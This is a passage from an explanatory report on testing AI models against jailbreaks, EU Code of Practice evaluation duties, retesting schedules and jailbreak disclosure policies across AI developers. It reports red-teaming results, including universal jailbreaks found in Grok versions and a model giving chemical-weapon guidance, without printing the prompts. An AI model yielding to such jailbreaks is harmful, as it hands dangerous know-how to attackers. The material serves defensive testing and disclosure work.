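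Providers that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to use both kinds of evidence. They have to identify risks using sources such as scientific papers and incident databases, then test for each one with methods such as benchmarks and red-teaming, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They also feed what they learn from monitoring a model after release back into the analysis. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) adds that evaluations must be reproducible.

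Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that providers also have to submit a report on the model before release and update it as the risks change. Drafters had discussed dropping independent outside evaluation, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) reports that the final version still requires it. Providers still set their own levels of acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same results from equally thorough tests and make different decisions about release.

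The pharmacy has no duties under this part of the code. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers, and its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the chapter to models, not the AI systems built on them. Laws on medicines and personal data still apply to the pharmacy, but they don't specify how it should test for jailbreaks.

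Guidance from CAISI and the UK's NCSC fills some of this gap, though it isn't legally binding. CAISI stresses that security tests must keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets. David C's advice to limit what the tools can do is probably more useful to a firm with little time for testing, since the pharmacy could add its approval field in a day.

### When results expire

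If the assistant blocks an attack on 3 December, the record of that test stays true, but it gradually becomes a worse guide to how the assistant will behave. How many tests the pharmacy needs to rerun depends on what has changed since then.

| Change | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All saved tests, a fresh catalogue run and some red-teaming |
| New or adjusted filter | All saved tests, plus ordinary questions that it might wrongly block |
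| Reworded instructions | All saved tests |
| New tool or data source | Red-teaming of the new part, plus any attacks dropped earlier for lack of a way in |
| Newly published attack | That attack, against the unchanged assistant |

#### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Timm and colleagues' tests of two versions of Grok show why a new model needs a full retest. The ten universal jailbreaks for biology were gone in Grok 4.5, but the other four domains had not improved, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall than in the earlier version.

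Grok's test results improved greatly in biology but not in cyber, so someone who retested only one of these domains would have misjudged how much safer the model had become overall. A customer couldn't have known from the version number which domains had improved.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July with a limit of about 30,000. The lower limit probably made little difference, because it may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses, and those still contained enough for the judge to assess.

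The 75% threshold is a bigger reason for caution. An attack that worked on 76% of biology requests in Grok 4.3 and 70% in Grok 4.5 would drop out of the count, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. The fall from ten to zero therefore shows that Grok's protection in biology improved, but not by how much.

#### Changes that nobody announces

A model can also change while keeping its name. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model released in three numerical formats, two of them compressed to save memory. On a set of long agent sessions, the smallest version's most likely next token matched the original's 96.82% of the time. Most of the mismatches are probably harmless, but a different token at the start of a response can turn a refusal into an answer. A hosting company that switches to a compressed version to cut costs may not think to tell its customers.

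The pharmacy can protect itself by rerunning its saved tests every night. Suppose a change to the model makes an old attack work again 10% of the time. Running each test five times a night would give a 41% chance of catching it on the first night (1 − 0.9^5) and about a 97% chance within a week (1 − 0.9^35). With 30 saved tests, that is 150 short conversations a night, which shouldn't cost much.

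Nightly tests can't detect an attack that nobody at the pharmacy knows about, so the pharmacy collects new reports every month, even if it has changed nothing.

### Warning defenders without helping attackers

The cycle depends on people reporting what they find, and they often have nowhere to send it. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, made this criticism in AI Frontiers in August 2026. They described the following routes for reporting a jailbreak:

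| Developer | Route |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
| Anthropic | A similar bounty, plus an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without an NDA |
| Google DeepMind | None in its disclosure programme, though users can flag a response inside the product |
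| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty programme, though it gives an email address |
| Meta | None in any disclosure programme |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's email address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, and both authors look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from better reporting channels. But most of their criticism concerns the companies' stated policies, which others can check.

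Because of the NDAs, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty may not be free to warn Google, even if it works on Google's models too. Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly lets people report the same jailbreak to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel under pressure after the government shut down Fable 5, and want it to do the same for biological and chemical weapons.

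Google says it leaves jailbreaks out because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right that a complete fix takes long-term work, it could use a report to block the attack in the meantime.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and alert every affected company at once, as CERT/CC has long done for software. Researchers from several American universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

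A skilled attacker may need only a general description of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues built most of their attacks from the ideas behind published jailbreaks, and an attacker can do the same. The pharmacy also needs the idea more than the wording to write a good test. Withholding the exact prompt therefore protects people less than it seems to, and it matters more who gets the description and when.

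Both FAR.AI and Gray Swan control this by giving different people different amounts of detail. FAR.AI sent its full report to the AI companies before publication and offers it on request to governments, developers and established researchers. The public version leaves out operational details. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to AISI and CAISI. It published only 95 attacks, which had all worked on the open-weight model Qwen but had not transferred to any closed model.

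Those 95 attacks pose little risk to users of closed models, but for the same reason they are of little use for testing such models. Gray Swan's arrangement could also leave a company unaware of an attack on a competitor's model that would work on the company's own model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families, so this could easily happen unless the government institutes pass on what they know.

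Attackers can use even a ranking with no technical detail to decide which model to try first. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), warns that someone who gets a refusal from one model can move on to the next, and it names the two models that were broken for under $300. Publishing the names still seems justified, because an attacker could try all four models in an afternoon without the ranking, while a pharmacy choosing a supplier is unlikely to run 1,500 attacks on each.
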